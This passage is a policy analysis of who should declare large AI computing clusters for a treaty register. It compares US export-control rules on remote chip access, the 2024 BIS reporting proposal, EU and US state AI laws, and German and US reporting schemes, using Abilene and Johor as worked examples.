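The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in March 2025, and it probably still is. The Department of Commerce had based it on two executive orders, and only the older one, on malicious cyber activity, stayed in force after the change of president.

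Customer checks returned as a condition of export in January 2026, when the Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, eased its policy on selling some chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 must certify that the recipient will screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access, and must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The exporter has to get most of this information from the recipient, just as European colocation operators have to get theirs from tenants. But the exporter can refuse to ship the chips until the recipient provides it, a remedy those operators lacked.

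### The export rule of November 2026

For years, US export controls largely did not cover renting out computing. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. A Chinese company that could not import a particular kind of chip could therefore use one in a third country over the internet.

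The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, while remaining open to public comment. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

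The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, covers licences and does not create a register, but it is the most recent attempt by any US agency to decide which company in the chain is responsible for a large block of AI computing. It requires a licence when chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Who needs the licence depends on when this happens.

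| Situation | Who needs the licence |
|---|---|
| Someone ships or transfers chips, knowing that the data centre will supply such companies | The exporter, reexporter or transferor |
| The data centre starts supplying them after the chips have arrived | The data centre's "owner, operator", or another party making the transfer |
| The data centre was already supplying them before the rule appeared | The "data center", within 90 days |

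In the simplest case, the hardware's seller has the duty. The rule reaches hardware operators mainly when the use of the chips changes. Under US export law, a new use or a new user can count as a transfer within a country, even if the chips stay in their racks. A cloud company that installed its chips for local banks and later signed up a Chinese AI developer could need a licence for the new contract. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, notes that this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips inside servers made outside the United States, however small their share of the product.

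The duty depends on what the exporter or transferor knows at the time of the transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether companies from the listed countries indirectly own them.

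A knowledge test is reasonable for facts about somebody else's business, such as who ultimately owns a customer, but a poor choice for the number of chips in a cluster. An operator can count its own machines, and a law that excused it for not knowing the total would reward it for not counting. A declaration law could hold the operator strictly to the hardware figures and apply a knowledge test only to what it reports about customers.

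The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

The American threshold, equal to 758 H100s, is about 47 times the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips. By the method Scher and colleagues used to choose 16 chips, 758 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans training. A state that used the American threshold for its declarations would therefore miss many clusters that could be used to break the treaty within a month.

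The two thresholds also measure different things. The American one counts only the computing that goes to the listed companies, whatever the size of the site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer without reaching the threshold, while one that rented all of its 800 chips to a single Chinese customer would exceed it. Applying the threshold requires knowing how a site's capacity is divided among its customers, and usually only the company that sells the capacity knows this. This is good evidence that the hardware operator is a useful source of information on customers, though a plain count of chips would not require that information.

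The total can come from one data centre or from several linked ones. Linked data centres, as Morrison Foerster describes the definition, are networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by renting a customer 400 chips in each of two buildings that work together.

The hardware operator is again the natural party to ask, because the landlord of one building may not know that the other exists. But the operator also designs the network and can change it, so it controls some of the facts that decide whether it must file. Morrison Foerster, for example, gives companies with several sites the ordinary legal advice to consider keeping computing for customers from the listed countries separate from the rest. The MIRI definition is harder to avoid in this way because it counts all chips in the same place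 together.

A data centre that was already supplying the listed companies has until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". The Bureau's guidance from May 2026 was more lenient, telling bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also makes contestable statements about the legality of earlier arrangements.

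An operator that applies for a licence reveals that it has been serving Chinese companies, perhaps for years, and may worry that the government will hold this against it. Operators that bought chips through doubtful channels would have the same fear about a first round of cluster declarations. Lawmakers could promise not to use a first declaration as evidence of earlier breaches, but this would let some offenders off.

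The rule's closest equivalent to a recurring declaration is a reporting requirement for chips sent to five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for these countries now need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that these companies must file monthly reports to keep the exemption. Morrison Foerster place the reporting duty on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. Under both accounts, an American cloud company that ships servers to its own site must report. If it buys them from a distributor in Singapore, the duty falls on the cloud company in Stan's account and on the distributor in Morrison Foerster's.

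### Which company is "the data center"?

In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses "data center" to mean both the place where chips are installed and the company that must investigate its customers and obtain licences. The double meaning causes no problems when one company owns the building and runs the machines.

Suppose instead that a Malaysian company owns and runs a building in Johor, a cloud company from Singapore installs 2,000 H100s there, and a developer with a Chinese parent later rents 1,000 of them. The cloud company is best placed to declare the cluster because it supplies the computing, possesses the chips and signed the contract that changed their use.

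The Malaysian company is harder to rule out than it should be. The property trade would call it the owner and operator of the data centre, and the Bureau used those words for changes of use. Whether it needs a licence depends largely on whether "making the transfer" describes all the parties on the list or only the last. If the phrase describes all of them, the company doesn't need one, because it has transferred nothing. This is probably the better reading, since a licence authorises a transaction and the company, as landlord, isn't party to one. If the phrase describes only the last party, the company would need a licence for a contract it may never have seen.

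In either case, a cautious landlord would start asking its tenants about their customers. If the Bureau responded to a breach by restricting exports to the building, the landlord and all its other tenants would lose business.

The double meaning also affects how chips are counted. If two cloud companies in the building each rented 500 H100s to Chinese customers, the building's total of 1,000 would be above the threshold, but each company's total would be below it. Neither would know about the other's customers, so the knowledge test would probably protect both. A declaration law has less reason to excuse ignorance, so its drafters would have to say whether they were counting by building or by company. They could avoid most of the trouble by dropping the term "data center operator" and naming the company that installs, networks and administers the chips.

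### Where the hardware operator is a poor fit

The Johor example also raises a problem of jurisdiction. Engineers can administer a cluster from another country, and the company that employs them may have no office where the chips are. Malaysia would then depend on a filing from Singapore for its own register, whereas its courts would at least have jurisdiction over the building's operator. A state could require foreign hardware operators to appoint a local representative before they install any chips, but it would need a way to detect those that did not.

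Colocation customers who own and run their own chips pose a different difficulty. Under a definition based on roles, each one is a hardware operator and must declare. This works well for a large company that fills a hall. In retail colocation, it produces many small declarants, most of them unknown to the authority, which then loses the advantage of supervising a few big firms. It also fails for the three firms with one eight-chip server each in a shared room, since none would reach the threshold alone.

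A cloud company can declare its machines without knowing who uses them at the end of a chain of resellers. If it rents whole machines to a second company, which rents them to a third, which sells computing to an AI developer, the first company still installs and repairs them. Resale is a problem only if the declaration must also name the user, because each company knows only its own customer. The Department of Commerce dealt with this in 2024 by making providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security instead included indirect access to computing, so that a middleman would not by itself remove the need for a licence. Either approach could work for naming users, but a provider would be passing on names that it had no good way to check.

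If a financing company owns the chips, the law could require it, rather than the operator, to declare the cluster. At HELO1 in Texas, the chips may belong to a subsidiary with no engineers, while CoreWeave's staff run them. Making the subsidiary declare would add a step without adding information, since it would copy CoreWeave's figures. The reason to involve the owner is that it may outlast the operator. After a default, the lenders could take the chips and hire another company to run them, or leave them switched off in the racks. A law could keep the duty with the operator and require the owner to report a change of ownership or the end of an operating contract. If no operator remained, the duty would pass to the owner.

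The hardest case is an operator whose only customer supplies the chips, specifies the network and decides when to replace machines, leaving the operator to do little more than maintenance. Oracle's customer-supplied hardware suggests that parts of this arrangement already exist at a large scale. Such an operator might argue that its customer runs the cluster. It would also have a strong commercial reason to comply if the customer asked it not to declare the cluster, as some European colocation operators apparently did when hyperscalers told them not to report.

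The definition can answer the first point, because the company whose technicians install and connect the machines can count them, whoever gives the orders. The pressure to keep quiet is more serious, but the hardware operator can resist it better than a colocation operator can. European tenants could leave a form incomplete by withholding their data. A customer at a site like Abilene cannot do this, because the operator already has the figures, and the customer would have to ask it outright to break the law. The operator might still be unable to say what its customer was training, so if the declaration has to cover the cluster's use, the state will need an answer from the customer.

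## The case for making the AI developer declare

Oracle's inventory at Abilene would not show whether OpenAI was using the machines to train a new model, serve ChatGPT's users or run thousands of small experiments. OpenAI decides that, and it can switch between these uses without changing the hardware. The MIRI draft restricts training more directly than it restricts owning chips, so the use of each cluster is the most important fact for the treaty's register to include.

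The developer is also the only party that can add up computing from several places. It might do most of a training run in Texas and finish it in Norway on machines rented from another company, and each provider would know only about its own part. Part of the MIRI definition almost depends on the developer, because chips count together if they share work over a network. Suppose three small hosting firms in different cities each have 12 H100s, too few to be a covered cluster. If a developer splits one training job among them, the 36 chips become a covered cluster, though the firms may not know about one another.

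Making the developer declare would also work well as OpenAI's role changes. A state would have OpenAI as the single declarant for every site the company used, whether it rented computing there or leased the building.

Supporters can also argue that the company that creates a risk should do the work of reporting it, and that the treaty exists because of what developers might build. This is a good reason to punish a developer that trains a banned model, but a weaker reason to make the developer file the declaration. An accurate register depends on the declarant having the right facts, whether or not that company creates the risk.

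### Duties on developers in law and in draft

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have already made the developer responsible for reporting on advanced models. The table compares two laws in force with the July text of a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Law or bill | Trigger | Deadline | Facts about the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A general-purpose model whose training uses more than 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks after the model passes the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will | None required in the notification, beyond what shows that the model meets the test |
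| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or starting to | None for the training itself; a public report on the model by the time of its release | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The same as California's, plus tests of revenue and spending for companies that must register | 90 days after the company qualifies, or one year after enactment if that is later | None |

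The European duty comes closest to a declaration. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission. Notice can come before training ends because, according to the recitals, developers plan large runs and allocate the computing in advance, so they can tell whether a model will pass the threshold. The same reasoning would support asking a developer to report a planned run under a treaty.

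Developers must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, including the computing resources and time used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Act does not require them to say where the chips were, so a company could comply without naming any data centre.

California's law has even less to do with hardware. It requires developers to publish information about their models and to report serious safety incidents, in most cases within 15 days. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, developers must report the most urgent incidents within 24 hours, and legislators raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. The revenue test applies only to large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a company with no revenue can still be a frontier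 developer.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required computing cluster operators to adopt written procedures for customers who rented enough computing to train a large model. SB 53 kept duties for developers but dropped those for cluster operators. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

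The July FRONTIER text would go further by creating a federal register of companies. A developer would have to join if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would give the Department of Commerce its business names, the addresses of its head office and every US office, its main owners and three contacts, but it would not have to say where its chips are. It would renew the filing each year, or sooner if those details changed or it transferred ownership of a model.

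The revenue test would also leave a gap, because a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and rented a giant cluster would not need to register if it had not yet sold anything.

### The three bills pending in December 2026

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two competing proposals. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service), and three House members have circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Under each, a new regulator in the Department of Commerce would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

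| Bill | Main duty on developers | Compute reporting |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Outside verification, without binding federal safety standards | None in the July text |
| MONITOR | Approval before releasing an advanced model | None in the published comparison |
| SAFE AI | Testing by government evaluators inside the company, and federal safety standards | None in the published comparison, but the regulator could limit "inputs" to development |

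The evidence that compute reporting is absent is strongest for the July version of FRONTIER, since Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes none either. The revised bill may differ, since the July version would have overridden state laws on the same subjects and the revision would not override stronger state laws. For MONITOR and SAFE AI, a short comparison could easily leave out a reporting clause. The SAFE AI sponsors' announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency from "frontier labs", but not clusters.

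SAFE AI is still the most likely of the three to produce compute reports. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, require companies to specify and keep to limits on capability growth or development inputs. Computing power is an obvious input. Officials would need figures to check compliance with a limit on it, and would presumably get them from the developer. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

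An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress was broader, with a single section on oversight of frontier models, chips and rented computing infrastructure. The current bills concentrate on developers, so they are good precedents for asking a developer about its models, but they offer little support for requiring it to declare a cluster.

### Why a duty tied to a model misses clusters

A model-based duty begins when a company trains a model or plans to, whereas a cluster-based duty begins once the chips are in place. Engineers may spend weeks testing a new cluster's network, while there is still no training to report. The same is true of a cluster that sits idle between customers, or one that only runs finished models for users. A treaty inspector would want all three in the register, because their owners could switch them to training at short notice.

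The thresholds widen the gap. By Scher and colleagues' method, a cluster of 1,000 H100s working on one model would take about 12 days to reach the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ operations, about four months to reach the EU's trigger and more than three years to reach California's. A developer could use that cluster to break the treaty many times without ever having to report to California. All of Abilene, working on one model, would reach California's trigger in little more than a day.

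Lower thresholds would help, but the filings would still list models rather than clusters. The two don't match one to one, because a cluster can train dozens of models and a model can use several clusters. The filings would also arrive at the wrong times for a register of clusters, because events in a model's life cycle trigger them rather than changes in the hardware.

The EU's duty depends on where a model is sold, so it covers a model trained in Texas and sold in France, but probably not one trained in France and sold only in Brazil. A treaty, by contrast, would oblige France to report the French cluster wherever the model ended up.

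A law could avoid these problems by making the developer declare all the clusters it uses, whatever it uses them for. The US reporting rule proposed in 2024 covered clusters as well as training runs, so one law can include both triggers. The developer would then report on machines it rents, and the objections to that are practical.

### Short rentals, small renters and foreign developers

A developer could rent a cluster, finish a run and leave between two updates of the register, since 1,000 H100s can reach the banned level in 12 days. Supporters of a developer's duty can answer that the law should require notice before each large run, as the MIRI draft does, rather than a filing at fixed dates. This would cover the run, but it would not keep the cluster in the register after the developer left, and the next renter might not arrive for months.

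Small renters are a more serious difficulty. A cloud company might divide 10,000 H100s among 1,000 customers, with ten chips each. No customer would reach the 16-unit threshold, and most probably wouldn't know what else is in the building. If only large renters had to declare, nobody would declare this cluster, but if every renter had to, the authority would receive 1,000 filings about one site, most of them from companies with no idea what to write. This problem has no good answer, and a state that relied on developers alone would miss much of ordinary cloud computing.

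Foreign developers pose the same jurisdiction problem as foreign hardware operators, but more often, because a developer needs only an account to rent a machine from abroad. The EU requires developers based outside it to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market there. This works because the developers want European customers. A country that hosts the chips but buys little from the developer has less leverage over it. That country could forbid local cloud companies from renting large clusters to developers that haven't filed a declaration. This would probably be effective, but the cloud companies would then do most of the enforcing.

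Heim and colleagues objected to self-reporting because the developer has an interest in understating its use. A developer near a limit gains directly from reporting a low figure. It can also influence the figure, because it decides what to call training and what to call an experiment, and whether two runs produced one model or two. The hardware operator has less to gain from miscounting its chips.

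Penalties are the usual answer to false declarations, but they have to be large. Under the July FRONTIER text, a company that put false information in its registration would face a fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year. The smallest spender required to register would have spent an average of about $333 million a year on AI development, so a full year's fine would add roughly 1% to its costs. Under the same text, fines for most other breaches of the reporting section could reach $1 million a day. A treaty law would need fines closer to that level, and an outside record, such as the operator's invoices, to show when a developer had lied.

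### When a renter controls the cluster

These objections are much weaker for an anchor renter, a developer that rents a whole site for years and has a say in its design. Even a foreign one has a large local commitment to lose. It may choose the type of chip, the network layout and the date of the next upgrade, and the site might never have been built without its contract. An ordinary cloud customer picks from what the provider offers and can leave without anyone redesigning the building.

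Accountants already have to decide when a customer controls something that another company owns. Under IFRS 16, the international standard on leases, a contract contains a lease if the customer gets substantially all the economic benefit from using an identified asset and has the right to direct its use. If the important decisions about its use are fixed in advance, a customer that designed the asset can count as directing its use. It counts against a lease if the supplier could in practice swap in another asset and profit from doing so. A law on clusters could borrow most of this test, and large companies already have staff who apply it to their contracts.

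An anchor renter can control a cluster's purpose without controlling its hardware. OpenAI can do so at Abilene, even though Oracle can switch off a machine there whatever OpenAI wants. The argument against counting an anchor renter as in control is that it may have no right to enter the building or move a chip, but that concerns only control over the hardware. The law should specify which kind of control counts, and for an anchor renter the sensible phrase is "directs the use".

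Three tests would identify most anchor renters without an argument about who influenced the design:

- **Share of capacity:** the renter and its affiliates take more than half of the cluster's computing capacity. Two renters can't both pass, so a cluster never has more than one anchor.
- **Length of term:** the contract lasts at least a year, counting renewals and options to extend. A year covers about four updates of the MIRI register, and counting renewals stops a company from signing a string of six-month contracts.
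- **Exclusive use:** other customers get less than a tenth of the rented machines' time. A renter could not escape by letting the operator resell a few idle machines at night.

A renter would have to pass all three. The numbers are judgement calls, but they sort some typical cases sensibly.

| Renter | Over half the capacity | A year or more | Exclusive use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Abilene | Yes | Probably | Probably | Anchor renter |
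| A laboratory that takes a whole 1,000-chip cluster for six weeks | Yes | No | Yes | Ordinary customer |
| A company that reserves 2,000 of 20,000 chips for three years | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary customer |

Some developers would no doubt rent 49% of a site to stay just below the threshold. They would still have to give notice of large training runs, so they would avoid only the duty that comes with control. A renter also may not know the size of the whole cluster, which it needs to calculate its share, so the hardware operator would have to tell a customer when it crossed the threshold.

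An anchor tenant should be responsible for reporting what the cluster is used for and for making sure it is on the register, but not for serial numbers, which it has no reason to hold. If the tenant faced a fine for a missing declaration, it would also have a reason to use its bargaining power to press the operator to file. Some of Europe's largest tenants reportedly pressed theirs not to.

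## The case for dividing the duty among several declarants

Under a divided duty, several parties each declare the facts they hold about one cluster. A law that had OpenAI report what it does at Abilene and Oracle list the chips there would be an example. The case for dividing the duty is that no party holds all the facts. At Abilene, Crusoe probably reads the electricity meters, Oracle keeps the inventory and OpenAI plans the training runs. A single declarant would have to get much of the information from companies that may have good reasons not to share it.

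American trade bodies described this problem in early 2024, when the government planned to make cloud companies report on their customers' large training runs. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, argued that AI developers mostly don't tell providers about their models, for legitimate business reasons, so asking providers would probably produce nothing. A joint letter from several associations, CCIA (2024), made a similar point about customers' training and security practices. According to USCBC (2024), a council of American companies that do business with China, the Stored Communications Act also bars cloud providers from disclosing customer records without legal process, with some exceptions.

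The difficulty these groups describe is real, although they wanted lighter duties for their members and may have overstated it. It mostly disappears if the developer reports directly to the state, because OpenAI would then not have to share its plans with Oracle.

Dividing the duty also makes lying harder. If Oracle left half its chips out of a declaration, its figures would not match Crusoe's electricity readings or OpenAI's account of the capacity it rents. To hide the chips, companies with different interests would have to coordinate, and each would risk a penalty for another's benefit. Dividing the duty would also make handovers easier. When Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion, the part of the declaration about the building could have stayed the same.

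### Four designs

The phrase "several parties should declare" covers at least four different laws.

| Design | How it works | What it would mean at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel filing | Everyone files everything | Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI each describe the building, the chips and the use |
| Split filing | Each party files its own part under a shared cluster number | Crusoe files the power, Oracle the chips and OpenAI the use |
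| Lead filing | One party files, and the others must supply what it lacks | Oracle files, and Crusoe and OpenAI must answer its questions |
| Fallback filing | One party files, and a fallback declarant must file if it does not | Oracle files, and Crusoe does so if Oracle has not |

Parallel filing is the easiest option to write into law, because lawmakers don't have to decide which company reports what, but it is also the most wasteful. Each company would have to report facts it doesn't have and would copy them from the others, so three matching declarations might all come from one spreadsheet. Parallel filing makes sense only for the few facts that all three companies know, such as the cluster's address.

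Split filing makes each company responsible for declaring what it knows. Before anyone can file, the cluster needs a number, which an authority could issue when the building gets its grid connection. Each company could then pass the number to its tenants in their contracts, but it could get lost at any step, especially in a chain of resellers. Split filing also leaves nobody responsible for noticing that a whole part is missing, even when every part that was filed is correct.

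With lead filing, the authority receives one complete document and knows whom to fine if it is late. The arrangement works only if the other companies have an enforceable duty to supply the lead filer with information. The EU's energy scheme for data centres had a lead filer but no such duty, and some tenants declined to answer. The lead filer would also see everything it passes on, including the developer's training plans. A law could let the developer send those plans directly to the authority, but that would be split filing for that part of the declaration.

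Fallback filing protects against a declarant that does not file, rather than one that lacks the facts. In the Johor example, if the cloud company from Singapore did not file, Malaysia could turn to the building's operator. The operator could give only an address, a power figure and its tenant's name, but that would be enough for an inspector to start with. The operator would need to know whether the cloud company had filed, so the authority could issue receipts, and the law could forbid the operator to supply power to a large cluster until it has seen a receipt.

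### The US rule proposed in 2024

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that might have created a divided duty by accident. The text in the Federal Register (2024) would have required any "covered U.S. person" to notify the Bureau each quarter if it engaged in either of two activities or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
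- "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines.

The second threshold is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s, which is more than 6,000 times the threshold in the MIRI draft and about a tenth of Abilene's estimated size. The Bureau did not say which number format to use, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a strict reading would halve the 101,000 figure.

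The Bureau would send questions after a notification, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.

The Bureau defined twelve terms, including "company", "model weights" and "United States", but not acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster. Several companies at Abilene could therefore reasonably have wondered whether the rule applied to them.

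| Party | Why it might be covered | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| The buildings' owners and Crusoe | They developed the site, and the machines stand in their buildings | They have leased the buildings to Oracle, and the machines are not theirs |
| Oracle | It bought the chips, installed them and keeps them running | No good argument |
| OpenAI | It has the use of the computing, and the site is the flagship of its own programme | It reaches the machines over a network and can't remove one |

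In law, possession usually means physical control, which would point to Oracle as the possessor. But lawyers also recognise constructive possession, which is the power to control a thing without holding it, and an anchor renter might have that power. A financing company that bought chips and never touched them would be "acquiring" a cluster even if it never possessed one.

Law firms explaining the proposal to clients used different terms for who had to report. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* referred to "AI developers and hardware providers", while Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024) referred to developers and owners. At a site like HELO1, the hardware provider and the owner may be different companies. Dorsey (2024) noted that when a US company lets a foreign developer use a cluster, the cluster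 "may or may not be in the possession" of the US company. The firm expected companies to add contract clauses giving them access to data they might have to report.

The Bureau's definition of a cluster was more helpful than the verbs it used. It counted machines together only if a chain of fast links joined them, so two cloud companies with separate networks in one building would have had two clusters. The three firms with unconnected servers in a shared room would not have had a cluster, even with a much lower threshold. The company that runs a network is best placed to know where that network ends.

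The definition of a "U.S. person" would not suit a treaty. It included any company organised under US law, with its foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) pointed out that the Bureau did not mention subsidiaries. An American company might therefore have had to report a cluster in Norway if it worked through a branch, but not if it worked through a subsidiary. A Singaporean company that administered a cluster in Texas from abroad might not have had to report it. A treaty would require the United States to report the Texan cluster and leave the Norwegian one to Norway.

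The timing of the reports was also wrong for a register. President Biden's order had told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. The rule changed "possess" to "coming into possession", so the trigger was getting a cluster rather than continuing to have one. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop, even if its cluster ran for another ten years.

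The order also called for each cluster's location and total computing power. The Bureau's list of topics for follow-up questions included neither, and concentrated on training, model weights and safety tests. The Bureau could have asked about other topics, but a landlord that decided out of caution that it possessed a cluster might have received a questionnaire about the security of model weights.

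### What the industry asked about, and what it didn't

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The Bureau was probably thinking of the big cloud companies and AI developers. If landlords and financing companies had also counted as possessing clusters, 15 might well have been too low.

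Three trade bodies, CCIA (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final*, 2024) and SIIA (letter, October 2024), said the estimate of reporting hours was too low. They asked for less frequent reports and guarantees of confidentiality, and CCIA and SIIA objected to sending sensitive information by email. All three also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already declared.

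None of the three asked who "possesses" a cluster. Their members may have assumed the answer was obvious. The Chamber's list of staff who would have to help with a report includes the teams that forecast customers' demand for computing, which suggests the Chamber was thinking of cloud providers. A company that owns, runs and uses its own clusters is covered whatever "possesses" means. Landlords and lenders had the most reason to ask, but they may not have realised that a rule about AI models could apply to them.

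*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, criticized computing thresholds as a poor measure of a model's risk. That criticism is fair for a rule about models but weaker for one meant to count hardware. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, recommended a voluntary reporting channel for individual employees and third parties. This would be useful in any of the four designs, because an engineer or a landlord could tell the authority about a cluster that the official declarant had left out.

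The proposal probably lapsed when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Bureau had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry, so a later administration could propose a similar rule if Congress keeps that power in force. The new rule would need stronger penalties, since Winston & Strawn put the current maximum for a wilful failure to answer at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

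The Bureau had already run a mandatory survey in January 2024, sending questions to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. Because officials choose who receives a survey, no company has to work out whether it possesses anything it must declare. This is practical for 15 companies but would not work for the thousands of smaller clusters that the MIRI draft might cover, whose owners would have to tell from the text of the law whether it applied to them.

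### Germany's two kinds of operator

German lawmakers have gone further than the Bureau in separating the roles. The heading of the reporting section in their Energy Efficiency Act, as listed in gesetze.legal's *Inhaltsübersicht EnEfG*, names operators of data centres and operators of information technology. The cabinet adopted a bill to amend the act on 24 June 2026, according to the digital-industry association Bitkom (2026). The bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), defines them as follows:

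- A data-centre operator owns the data centre or the colocation space, or has comparable rights to use it.
- An IT operator keeps IT equipment in a data centre, as its owner or with comparable rights, and is not the operator of that data centre.

The data-centre operator would file the report, and IT operators would have a new duty to cooperate with that operator. This is lead filing, with the duty that the EU scheme lacked. A data-centre operator that files late or incompletely could be fined up to €50,000, but an IT operator that withholds data needed for the report would face no penalty, because the cabinet's bill does not list failure to cooperate as an offence.

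The German Datacenter Association, whose members include colocation companies, complained about this before the cabinet acted, in its *Position zum Entwurf eines „Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). It called the duty to cooperate plausible but too weak, because IT operators would have little incentive to comply, and wanted them to collect their own figures. By contrast, the internet-industry association eco objected that the definition of IT operators goes beyond EU law and covers equipment outside the directive's scope. That objection would not apply to a law on AI clusters, which would have its own scope.

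Germany already seems willing to place other duties directly on tenants. Under the bill, an IT operator with at least 50 kW of installed equipment would have to set up its own energy or environmental management system. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, 50 kW would supply about 60 H100-equivalents. If a company that size can run a management system, it can probably also declare its chips.

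The definitions would need revising before they could apply to clusters, because they depend on property rights rather than on who does the job. At Abilene, the joint venture that owns the buildings would be a data-centre operator. Oracle has a 15-year lease on all eight buildings, which arguably gives it rights comparable to an owner's, so it might be a data-centre operator too. If so, it could not be the IT operator, and the site would have two leads and nobody obliged to help them. Crusoe, which probably runs the buildings, would count only through its share in the joint venture.

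### One representative for all the owners

American greenhouse-gas reporting rules let a facility's owners and operators choose who reports for them. Under section 98.4 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, they must select a single "designated representative" for each reporting facility, by an agreement that binds them all. The representative certifies and submits the reports, which bind every owner and operator, so no company can later disown them.

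Letting the companies choose who files is attractive for a site like Abilene. The state would not have to decide between Crusoe and Oracle, because the companies know their own contracts and could pick whoever is best placed to file. A law could make the hardware operator the default declarant if they failed to agree.

Having the parties agree on one representative suits a power station with three owners better than a building with forty tenants. In retail colocation, customers who have never met could hardly agree on one. A developer that rents computing may be neither an owner nor an operator, so the law would have to make it a party to the agreement. The declaration is also less reliable, because the authority receives only one agreed account and has nothing to compare it with.

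The programme's future is doubtful. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to remove the reporting duties of most kinds of facility and suspend reporting for most of the oil and gas industry until reporting year 2034. In February 2026, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October and changed nothing else. The proposal was not yet final at that point. If it becomes final as written, the regulations may still provide for a designated representative, but hardly any facilities would need one. The agency's reasons concern the cost and value of collecting emissions data, so they are not evidence against using a designated representative.

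### Letting equipment operators report for themselves

The Uptime Institute wants the European Commission to stop collecting tenants' figures through colocation companies. Under its proposal, the companies that run the servers would report their computing capacity and data traffic directly to the EU database, with a code for each facility. The building's operator would keep reporting on the building, and the shared facility code would link the two filings.

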